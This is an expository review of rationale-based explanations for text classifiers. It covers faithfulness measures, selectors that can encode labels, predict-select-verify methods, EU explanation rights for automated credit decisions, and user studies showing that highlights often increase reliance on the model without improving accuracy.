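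Someone who has the evaluator can use an even shorter code. He can try each word of the review until the evaluator, given only that word, predicts the label he wants to signal. A single word is then enough to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without the evaluator, he can train his own copies, since the training procedure and data are known. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and chose the word by their vote. The evaluator was then right 84.0 per cent of the time from one word, compared with 89.0 per cent for the model that used the code.

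A word that someone found by querying the evaluator may reflect only the evaluator's quirks, whereas the words in the longer code are evidence for the label.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The measures can disagree even when nobody tries to manipulate them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one that gives the fraction of important words that must be removed before the predicted label changes. It reports that the explanations that do best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency.

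*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To see how, suppose a classifier gives the review "The film is never dull and the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive.

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | From the remaining words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
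|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "never" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "never dull". The word "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, but removing it changes little because "never dull" is also praise. "Never" means nothing by itself, but removing it makes the review call the film dull. Neither score is wrong when sufficiency favours "superb" and comprehensiveness favours "never".

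Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because it is left unspecified whether a rationale's words are meant to be enough for the prediction or whether the prediction is meant to depend on them. One must settle this before checking the rationale's accuracy. They analyse eight measures by what each compares, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how each combines the results. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's use.

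Their main case is a refused loan. American lenders must tell the applicant the "principal reasons" for a refusal and may not leave any of them out. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with the profile of an approved one. Their method replaces the applicant's values with the approved profile's for groups of related features, such as credit history, and identifies the groups that change the score most on average. With text, the brewery could similarly replace "lovely amber color" with "dull brown color", which a reviewer might have written, instead of deleting the phrase. The drop in the rating would then measure the effect of that specific change, though a different replacement could give a different result.

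For a classifier that reads the whole text, comprehensiveness is useful to a developer who suspects that a prediction depends on the wrong words. If the score is low, she should check whether the remaining words provide the same evidence before concluding that the rationale is unfaithful. Sufficiency is useful to someone who wants to know whether a short extract would have led the model to the same prediction. Both scores are more informative if the model has trained on fragments, and both should be compared with the scores of randomly chosen words. Neither is a good basis for ranking different models.

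Agreement with people is the right measure when the goal is to find the text people would mark, as when a fact-checker wants the sentences that support a claim. FEVER's annotators agreed well enough for a single reference annotation to make sense. For hate speech, comparing the model with each annotator separately would be better, because a model that agrees with a minority of annotators could otherwise look inaccurate.

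DeYoung and colleagues regard select-then-predict models as faithful by construction and report only how well their rationales agree with human ones. This overlooks the possibility that the selector encodes the label in its choice of words. EVAL-X can help detect such codes, but it would not have detected the ten-word code for film reviews.

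## Does showing what the predictor read justify its prediction?

Lei and colleagues call rationales "interpretable justifications" for a model's predictions. Anyone who offers a passage as a justification claims both that its words caused the prediction and that they are a good reason for it, but either claim can be true without the other.

Two models might both rate the beer's appearance in the cardboard review at 0.8, as the reviewer did. One is a select-then-predict model with the position code described earlier, in which the eighth word stands for 0.8. Its rationale is "faintly", which caused the prediction but is no reason to think the beer looks good. The other model reads whole reviews and has learned to predict 0.8 whenever a review begins with "pours", because reviewers who start that way tend to be generous. A separate program highlights "lovely amber color" as the rationale for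 this model's prediction. That phrase is a good reason for a high rating, but the model would have predicted 0.8 without it.

Experiments on the model can test the causal claim by changing the words and checking whether the prediction changes. Whether the words are a good reason for the prediction depends on what an appearance rating should measure, which a person has to judge because no experiment on the model can settle it. Her judgement is of little use if she is looking at the wrong words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this problem remains with select-then-predict models, even though the predictor receives only the words she is shown.

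### The dominant selector

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A select-then-predict model wrongly classifies it as negative, with "disappointed" as the rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive. In effect, the selector determined the negative label from "Iran", then selected a different word that would lead the predictor to the same label. They call a selector that does this a dominant selector.

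Some made-up numbers show how training could produce it. Suppose 200 reviews contain "disappointed", and only half of them are negative, because many say "not disappointed". Forty of the 200 also mention Iran, and 36 of those are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when the review mentions Iran, then

$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{"disappointed" in the text}) = \tfrac{100}{200} = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{negative} \mid \text{"disappointed" selected}) = \tfrac{36}{40} = 0.9.$$

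The predictor learns to treat "disappointed" as strong evidence, and it is as accurate as it would have been if it had read "Iran" in the same reviews instead.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the selector could have passed the word "Iran" to the predictor. It leaves the word out because it is also trained to match human-marked rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason for disliking a film. Training on human marks therefore hides the word that determined the prediction. The resulting rationale would agree well with an annotator's marks and also count as faithful by the narrow standard.

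The arithmetic is the same as for the full stop that became a signal for positive reviews. A reader would be suspicious of a rationale that consists of a full stop, but "disappointed" looks like an understandable mistake about a mildly critical remark. A developer who saw it might collect more reviews with mild complaints, even though the fault lies in what the model has learned about Iran. Predicting the decision from the mask alone, as Jacovi and Goldberg did to look for codes, would not necessarily reveal the problem either, because the signal is in an ordinary word rather than in its position.

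Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder. The reviewer finds it nice, strong and sturdy, but a little too expensive, and the clamps tend to fall off. One imaginary model selects only "nice" and predicts "positive". Its predictor receives only that word, so the selector must have weighed the pros and cons. Another model selects enough of the review to serve as a summary, and its predictor then makes the decision. The second rationale seems to offer a way to check a claim that the product's sturdiness played no part. Jacovi and Goldberg write only that the claim "appears to be" safer there. This caution is justified because that selector also received the whole review and could have determined the answer in advance.

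### What people read into highlighted words

In each of these cases, the screen shows nothing false, but the reader misinterprets it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this mistake using research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to an action. Social attribution adds an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People readily attribute intentions even to things without minds. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Likewise, someone who notices that a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the program "believes" doctors are men.

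In a select-then-predict model, the selector hides some words and the predictor responds to the rest, so the rationale correctly represents how the prediction was caused. But readers also assume the selection had a purpose. They may take it as a summary, chosen before there was an answer, or as evidence, chosen to support an answer already reached. Jacovi and Goldberg split these two readings into separate claims and check whether a model's design guarantees them. The last column covers their own alternative, in which the prediction comes first.

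| What a reader may assume about the words | Reading | Select-then-predict | Predict-select-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | Evidence | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| The model selected them after deciding | Evidence | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| They suffice for the decision | Both | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| The model selected them irrespective of the decision | Summary | Not guaranteed | False by design |
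| The model selected them before deciding | Summary | Not guaranteed | False by design |
| They include everything that informed the decision | Summary | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

In their terms, an explanation is "aligned" if it gets the causal chain right and also matches what people assume about its purpose. Select-then-predict models guarantee none of the six assumptions, because the selector may have determined the answer before selecting the words. This verdict seems too harsh for sufficiency. The predictor did reach its answer from the selected words alone, so they were enough for that predictor. But the design can't guarantee that they would be enough for a reader who doesn't know how the selector chose them.

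A select-then-predict model could match the summary reading if its selector produced true summaries and never had access to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2021 that this was hard and that no existing model did it. The stricter version of the overdose system mentioned at the start comes closer than most because its extractor looks for a predefined list of variables.

Jacovi and Goldberg firmly reject making rationales more convincing as a way to rule out strange-looking codes. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the model reached its decision, and may not want to be persuaded that it was right. If the model is wrong, training for persuasiveness makes its error harder to find, which they consider an ethical problem as well as a technical one. The Iran example supports them, because training on human marks led the selector to choose the more respectable word.

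### Predict, then select, then verify

Their alternative reverses the order. The predictor reads the full text and makes the final prediction, $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$. The selector then looks for a mask $h$ that satisfies

$$m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y},$$

and the program verifies this by running the predictor on the selected words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, because the decision already exists. The predictor has to handle fragments as well as whole texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg use BERT, which learned its language by filling in missing words, and add randomly masked texts to its training.

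The new order also removes the loss of accuracy that usually comes with select-then-predict models. Jacovi and Goldberg consider that loss a failure in its own right, since people can highlight their reasons without doing the task less accurately.

In exchange, the model gives up exclusion, as Brinner and Zarrieß's self-training model does. Suppose the full-text predictor calls the film review negative because of "Iran", and would also call it negative if it received only "disappointed". The highlight "disappointed" then passes verification, and the reader still can't see that "Iran" caused the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the highlight supports the decision, not that it contains everything behind it. But a reader who takes "supports" to mean "caused" will make the same mistake as with the dominant selector. The check also lets trivial highlights through, and Jacovi and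 Goldberg concede that "nice" would still be poor evidence about the book holder when the model predicts before it selects.

To get more informative highlights, they ask for a contrast. Explanations usually answer the question "why this rather than that?", even if nobody states the alternative. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank at all, but not why he chose water over tea. For a classifier, the user names the label she expected, $\hat{c}$, and marks words $h$ that she thinks support it. The program runs the predictor on those words. If it does not return $\hat{c}$, she has learned that it doesn't treat her evidence as she does. If it does, the program looks for the shortest addition $h_\Delta$ that restores the model's actual prediction $c$:

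$$h_c = \operatorname*{argmin}_{h + h_\Delta} |h + h_\Delta| \quad \text{such that } |h_\Delta| > 0 \text{ and } m_p\big((h + h_\Delta) \odot x\big) = c.$$

A version without a user starts from the longest selection that leads to $\hat{c}$. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a news story about a Siemens mobile phone with a fault that might hurt the company's earnings. The correct label is business, but the model predicted science and technology. Without the headline, it would have predicted business. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the prediction to science and technology. This tells a developer much more than a highlight on "phone" does, because it isolates the words that changed the prediction.

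However, the procedure isolates them for a fragment of the story, and doesn't test other words in the full text that may matter in combination. It also searches by brute force. If the user has marked 19 words of a 145-word review, there are 126 single words, 7,875 pairs and 325,500 sets of three to try. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the method with a few news stories chosen from the model's errors, and don't test whether it helps anybody.

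Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a person could dispute a decision by giving the predictor only part of the text. Suppose the predictor's output goes against a client, but the client's lawyer believes that a certain paragraph supports her case. If the predictor, given that paragraph alone, does not predict a win for the client, the lawyer can object that it misclassifies the paragraph. If it does predict a win, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that she can't make this objection, because the paragraph counted in the client's favour and other words outweighed it. She could still argue that those words should not have outweighed it. A contrastive highlight would show her which words might have done so, but not why they should carry more weight.

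### The case against calling these models interpretable

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, find the same weakness but draw the opposite conclusion. They want the rationale to come before the prediction, and people to understand how the selector picks it. They also object that contrastive highlights run into the out-of-distribution problem, which training on masked texts should reduce but may not eliminate.

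Their central argument is a counterexample in which an ordinary classifier $c'$ reads the whole text and predicts a label. A selector $s'$ then picks the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor $c$ learns to reproduce the label from the selection. The finished model is as accurate as $c'$ and is formally a select-then-predict model, but all the reasoning takes place in $c'$, which nobody can interpret. Zheng and colleagues add that the third component from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which predicts the label from the leftover words, would not help. The selector could pass on all the real evidence together with the cue, and the predictor would use only the cue. The gap at the start of the text would probably reveal this particular cue, but a cue made of ordinary evidence would be much harder to find.

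In the next version of the example, which has such a cue, the selector picks the three most positive words if $c'$ has predicted "positive" and the three most negative if it has predicted "negative". For the book holder it might pick "nice", "strong" and "sturdy", even if $c'$ predicted "positive" because of the review's length. One can then train a single network to imitate $c'$ and $s'$ together, and the result looks like any other selector. Zheng and colleagues worry that a flexible selector could learn to work this way without anyone intending it. The random masks of REAL-X would not rule this out, for the same reason that they can't rule out signals like "superb".

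From this they conclude that whether a rationale justifies a prediction depends on whether people understand the selector. People who understood it could see that it imitates $c'$ and reject it. For people who don't, accepting its selection at face value is no better than accepting an ordinary classifier's prediction at face value. They compare the rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Those numbers also cause the prediction, and similar images have similar numbers, yet hardly anyone considers them an explanation, because nobody understands the network that produced them. The comparison overlooks that a person can read "lovely amber color", disagree with it, or hand it to someone else for a second opinion, but can't do any of this with a list of numbers.

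No standard method exists for interpreting a selector, so Zheng and colleagues tested a weaker property, whether people can foresee what it will select. They trained the 2016 method and Bastings and colleagues' model to sort film-review sentences into five grades, then replaced single words with synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". People checked 100 of these changes and found that 91 left the sentiment the same, and that in all 91 the same rationale would still support the prediction.

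The rationale often changed even when the prediction did not. This happened in 33.5 per cent of cases for Bastings and colleagues' model and in 22.6 per cent for the 2016 method. Most of these changes involved a single word. For the 2016 method, 78.3 per cent of the changes in selection were at the replaced word itself, which is not very surprising. For Bastings and colleagues' model, only 29.6 per cent were, so most of the changes involved words that had not been replaced, often five or more words away from the one that had. That model was also more accurate (47.3 per cent, against 43.3).

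Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten of a model's real selections and had to match rationales to the original and altered versions of 20 other sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. The test is hard because the two versions differ by only one synonym, so someone could fail it and still know roughly which kinds of words the selector prefers. The instability may also be harmless when a sentence contains several equally good pieces of evidence. Still, users who compare two similar cases will often see different words highlighted, and the difference may not mean anything.

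### What exclusion is worth

The best reply on behalf of select-then-predict models is that knowing what the predictor did not read is valuable in itself, even if a rationale doesn't show any reasoning. Similarly, if an examiner marks scripts without names, a candidate can be sure that her name didn't lower her mark, although she knows nothing about how the examiner weighs an argument.

But the comparison holds only if whoever prepares the scripts removes the names by a fixed rule. A selector is more like a clerk who reads each script, including the name, and then decides which pages the examiner will see. The examiner doesn't know the name, but the candidate's mark may still depend on it. For the same reason, a lawyer's objection that the model ignored an important paragraph is weaker, since the selector may have used that paragraph to decide what to pass on.

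A narrower but still useful guarantee remains, which is that an excluded word can affect the prediction only by changing the selection. Someone who replaces "Iran" with "Hawaii" need only compare the two selections to see whether the country could have mattered. Zheng and colleagues are right that the selector needs examining, but wrong if they mean that such a model is in no way easier to examine than an ordinary classifier. The guarantee is strongest when the selection follows a rule that people can read, such as "pass on only the section about employment". Changes to the other sections could not then affect the result, so nobody would have to test them one at a time.

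### What a person affected by the decision is owed

European law offers a test of whether such explanations would satisfy the people a decision affects. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not provided it. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked what the agency must do to comply.

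*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that explanation is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must submit that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

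Suppose the agency had used a select-then-predict model on a written file about the customer and sent the customer the rationale "two late payments in 2019". This would supply part of what the Court requires. The customer could check whether the payments really were late and point out that the file also records five years of prompt payment, which the predictor did not receive. The words "actually applied" also favour a rationale over a fluent explanation written afterwards.

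However, the passage would not show how the model used the late payments, or what principle makes them outweigh the years since. It might not fully show which data the agency used either, because the selector read the entire file. Nor would it show what the model would have predicted from different data. To find that out, the agency would have to change the file, for example to one late payment, and run the whole model again. A contrastive highlight comes closer, but it adds and removes words, while the customer wants to know what would have happened if the facts had been different. At best, the customer can use the rationale to choose which facts to try changing.

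Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a further right, which appears from the text to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. This is not easy to establish, because shortly before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments did not postpone.

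Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that no system is high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The lender has a better argument in another amended provision, which says that if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, the provision exempts every private credit-scoring system now in use until its design changes significantly after the rules start. The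 GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

The right, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), covers decisions that rest on the output of a listed high-risk system. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A person has the right if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little in a case like the Austrian one.

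A highlighted passage could be one of those main elements if the late payments did weigh heavily, but it could not explain the system's role. A bank employee might refuse everybody below a certain score, or she might treat the score as one consideration among several and have refused this applicant because of his income. The rationale would be identical in both cases because it describes what happened inside the model, while the applicant is complaining about what the bank did with the result.

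## Do rationales help the people who see them?

A bank employee who reads "two late payments in 2019" beside a low score may search the file for better years, or she may feel surer about the refusal. The model's design doesn't determine which, so researchers have shown rationales to people and recorded their answers. The results depend heavily on the task. A rationale may be enough for someone to guess a label, but may not help her decide whether to follow a model's advice when she has the whole text.

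### Guessing the label from the rationale

Jain and colleagues asked people to predict the labels of 100 film reviews and 100 passages from the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC. Three crowd workers saw only the rationale for each text, and the majority's answer counted. The rationales came from FRESH, which trains its predictor only after the selection is complete, from the 2016 method, and from a program that chose words at random. Each source supplied both unbroken spans and scattered words. The table gives the percentage of labels the workers got right.

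| Source of the words | Film reviews, one span | Film reviews, scattered words | MultiRC, one span | MultiRC, scattered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| 2016 method | 88 | 84 | 57 | 66 |
| FRESH | 92 | 87 | 69 | 65 |

The workers were right on 99 per cent of the film reviews and 87 per cent of the MultiRC examples when they saw the passages that annotators had marked as evidence.

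FRESH's 92 per cent is only modestly better than the 84 per cent for a random span. The film reviews average 728 words and the rationales cover about 30 per cent of each, so a span averages over 200 words, and few critics write that much without revealing their opinion. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so 34 of the 42 points by which FRESH beats guessing are available from any long stretch of the review, and only eight come from choosing the stretch well. On MultiRC, FRESH's lead over the random span is four passages in 100, which could easily be chance.

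The choice matters much more when the words are scattered. FRESH's scattered words beat random ones by 22 points on film reviews, and the workers rated them 3.63 out of 5 for readability on average, against 2.07 for the random words. All three kinds of span scored at least 3.8. Even a random span shows its words in context, so a method that selects spans needs random spans as its baseline.

The test also checks whether the selected words conveyed the label to the predictor in code, through their position or punctuation. If they had, people should have done much worse than the predictor with the same words. On film reviews, people did about as well, getting 88 per cent right from the 2016 method's spans, while its predictor had an F1 score of 0.83.

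Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is easy to interpret. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a select-then-predict model that lets the user set the rationale's length, and applied it to 100 film reviews that it classified correctly. From each review they extracted rationales of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the text, along with random selections of the same lengths. None of the 110 crowd workers saw the same review twice. The researchers replaced the hidden words with dots of random length so that workers couldn't tell how long a review was.

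When shown 10 per cent of the text, the workers were right 61 per cent of the time with the model's rationales and 63 per cent with random words. The rationales did better than random words at greater lengths. At 40 per cent, the workers' F1 scores for negative and positive reviews were 0.80 and 0.81 with the rationales, and 0.70 and 0.71 with random words. The gains levelled off beyond that length. Most earlier work on these reviews had selected between 10 and 30 per cent of the text, so a penalty that leaves just enough words for the predictor may leave too few for a person. Shen and colleagues give the example of a selector that picks "life-affirming" but omits the "not" before it.

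The two-point gap at the shortest length doesn't show that rationales are worse than random words, because the significance test that Shen and colleagues report compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. All the evidence also comes from one model and one collection of reviews. Still, if rationales help readers no more than random words do, readers gain nothing from the effort of building the model.

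People can guess a film's rating from a few phrases without knowing anything about the classifier. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* tests whether they learn how the classifier behaves. Participants edited texts to lower its confidence, first with highlights to guide them and later without. When the classifier was linear, participants who had seen its word weights in the first phase lowered its confidence more in the second phase than participants who had not. When the classifier was BERT, highlights from popular explanation methods made no difference, but word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. Reading a single general list of word weights may therefore be a faster way to learn most of what a series of rationales would show about the model.

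### Taking advice from a better model

Most users have the whole text in front of them and want to know whether to believe the model. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) studied this with hotel reviews, half genuine and half fakes written by crowd workers. The study's linear classifier correctly classified 87 per cent of the 320 test reviews. In each condition, 80 crowd workers judged 20 reviews each. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights, with darker blue for larger weights.

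| What the workers saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The predicted label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlights | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the label helped only slightly. Together with the label they added over ten points, which looks like good evidence that they are useful. But a worker could also gain those points by simply agreeing with the model more often. If she accepts a share $t$ of its predictions without regard to whether they are right, her expected accuracy is

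$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1 - t) = 0.13 + 0.74\,t.$$

With highlights, the workers accepted 78.7 per cent of the predictions. Someone who accepted that share at random would be right 71.2 per cent of the time. The workers were right 72.5 per cent of the time, only 1.3 points better, so almost all of their gain came from agreeing more often rather than from telling good predictions from bad.

Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random, which raised workers' acceptance of the model's predictions to 73.4 per cent. The real highlights raised it further, so the workers did respond to which words were highlighted. One of them had noticed that a fake review in the instructions was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. But part of the effect does not depend on evidence. Workers followed the model more when they were falsely told it was 50 per cent accurate than when they were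 told nothing about its accuracy. This difference disappeared when they were also told that 50 per cent meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

The workers were right to follow this model because it was much better at the task than they were. But in any experiment with such a model, highlights that increase agreement with it will look helpful, whatever they contain.

### Taking advice from a model that is often wrong

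In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) made sure that people could not do well by trusting the model. They showed people comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked what share of readers would find each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The true answers came from the opinions of a separate group of 108 workers. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their model had misjudged, and it was right only 37.5 per cent of the time when judged against the workers' opinions.

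The experiment is especially relevant because the highlights came from a select-then-predict model, so they marked exactly the words its predictor had received. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced the model, which was meant to help moderators decide faster and more consistently by giving them complete explanations. As in Yu and colleagues' model, the selector is trained against a second predictor that reads the leftover words, so it learns to mark all the abuse in a comment.

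In the main experiment, 480 workers (80 per condition) each judged 48 comments. "One passage" means the highlight covered only the most toxic part of a comment. The keywords came from a separate linear classifier that did not use the context.

| Prediction shown | Highlights | Correct answers | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
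| No | Complete | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Yes | None | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Yes | Complete | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Yes | One passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Yes | Keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

Workers who saw the prediction agreed with the model more often, but adding highlights changed neither their agreement nor their accuracy. No group did significantly better than the workers who had no help. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Complete highlights did no better than a single passage or a list of rude words, which is disappointing because so much work has gone into making rationales comprehensive.

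Complete highlights did save two seconds per comment when workers also saw the model's prediction. Without a prediction, complete highlights raised the share of answers that underestimated toxicity from 27.6 to 35.3 per cent and lowered the share that overestimated it from 17.9 to 13.3 per cent. The model tends to highlight nothing in comments it classifies as harmless, so workers may have assumed that text without highlights was harmless. For moderators, whose job is to find abuse, that would outweigh the time saved.

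### Working with a model of equal skill

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's, in which people did better with a model's explained predictions than on their own. In all eight, the model did better alone than with the person, so removing the person would have improved accuracy. Bansal and colleagues looked for cases where a person and a model together do better than either alone, which requires that each can correct some of the other's mistakes.

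The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks and ended up with about 100 in each condition. One task was to judge whether a beer review was positive, using 50 clear reviews, of which the classifier labelled 84 per cent correctly. Workers without help got 82 per cent right. Workers who saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence got 89 per cent right, better than either the workers or the classifier alone. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted label gave 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were similar for book reviews and for questions from a law school admission test. The admission questions came with written arguments instead of highlights, because it was unclear how highlighting could show the logic of an answer.

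The workers' behaviour changed in a way the averages don't show. On the beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the predicted answer made workers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. The beer classifier was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one point on those offsets a loss of more than five points on the other eight. Over-reliance can therefore rise considerably while overall accuracy stays the same.

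Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy on them by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that workers therefore learned to be wary of it.

Poor highlights might have caused this result, so one of the researchers also chose convincing phrases by hand. Workers saw the best evidence for both labels whenever the model's confidence was below about 89 per cent. They agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, as intended, but were not significantly more accurate than workers who saw only the confidence. Workers who doubt a prediction still have to find the right answer themselves. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of the workers who saw this evidence called the model's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, so workers' satisfaction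 is a poor guide to whether explanations improve their accuracy.

The error rates in these experiments partly reflect how the researchers chose the texts. On an ordinary mix of Wikipedia comments, the toxicity classifier put 86 per cent in the right quarter. If a model misjudged only two beer reviews in 100, a person could accept every prediction and rarely be wrong. The results therefore apply to models that make mistakes about as often as their users, or more often. Such models were easy to set up for film and beer reviews in 2020, but studying them now probably requires harder tasks.

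### What it costs to check

One could conclude that people are simply credulous. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think they are making a reasonable choice. A person can do the task alone, check the model's answer or accept it unchecked, and she weighs the effort of each against what she stands to gain. In a simple version of this idea, the model is wrong with probability $q$, catching an error is worth $v$, and checking costs $c$ in effort. Checking then pays if

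$$q\,v > c.$$

Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each beer review they classified correctly, plus bonuses for exceeding 90 and 95 per cent accuracy. The model was wrong on 16 per cent of the reviews, so checking a prediction was worth at most 0.8 cents on average, excluding bonuses. A review took about 17 seconds, so accepting most predictions would have been a sensible way to earn the money.

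An explanation can change this choice by lowering $c$. If judging the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments had this problem. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when the task is hard to do alone and when the explanation is easy to understand.

They tested this with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, as in the earlier studies. On harder mazes, people who received explanations accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who received only predictions. The reduction was larger when the explanations took less effort to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In a final study, participants placed a higher monetary value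 on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Mazes are a favourable case, however, because anyone who follows a route to the exit knows that the route is right. A reader can quickly confirm that a highlighted word such as "superb" is praise, but she doesn't yet know that the review is positive, because a later passage may be critical. To rule out contrary evidence she has to read the rest, which is the work that the highlight was meant to save her.

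The maze results should therefore carry over best to long documents in which one passage settles the question, such as ERASER's reports of medical trials. If a model says that a treatment lowered blood pressure and points to the sentence that reports the result, a doctor can check the claim in seconds. People can read a whole Wikipedia comment or beer review in less than 20 seconds, so the cost-benefit account would predict that rationales fail to help with these short texts. Those failures are weak evidence against rationales for long texts. But success with long texts is so far only a prediction from the maze results, and it still needs to be tested on long texts.

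Another possible remedy is to make people think harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this, for example by making participants wait before they could see an explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.

### What people already believe

Someone who does check a prediction needs grounds for overruling it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided. Half of them read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had. They judged 16 biographies first without help, then again with a model's prediction, which was wrong for six. The prediction came with LIME highlights for eight biographies and, for the other eight, with two similar biographies from the training data, each shown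 with its true profession and the model's prediction for it.

Participants overruled the model for three kinds of reasons. Some had their own strong view of the answer. Some thought the highlighted words were poor evidence, or that a similar biography pointed to another profession. Others saw signs that the model was unreliable, most clearly when it had been wrong about both similar biographies.

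Highlights seem to have weakened people's own views. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the colours instead of reading. These remarks fit the time savings in the toxicity experiment and the comments that Bansal and colleagues collected, in which 29 participants described using explanations to read faster and only 17 described using them to check the model's reasoning.

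Participants had already answered without help, so comparing their first and final answers shows what the advice changed. The table shows how often their final answer was right in the biography task.

| First answer | Model's prediction | Right in the end, with highlights | Right in the end, with similar biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
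| Wrong | Right | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that only such a comparison can separate the influence of advice from mistakes that people would have made anyway. Two of the measures they discuss correspond to the middle rows. The first is how often people who started out wrong switched to the model's right answer, which was 72 per cent of cases with highlights and 58 per cent with similar biographies. The second is how often people who started out right resisted the model's wrong answer, which was 41 per cent with highlights and 75 per cent with similar biographies. People were therefore more likely to accept good advice with highlights than with similar biographies, but less likely to resist bad advice.

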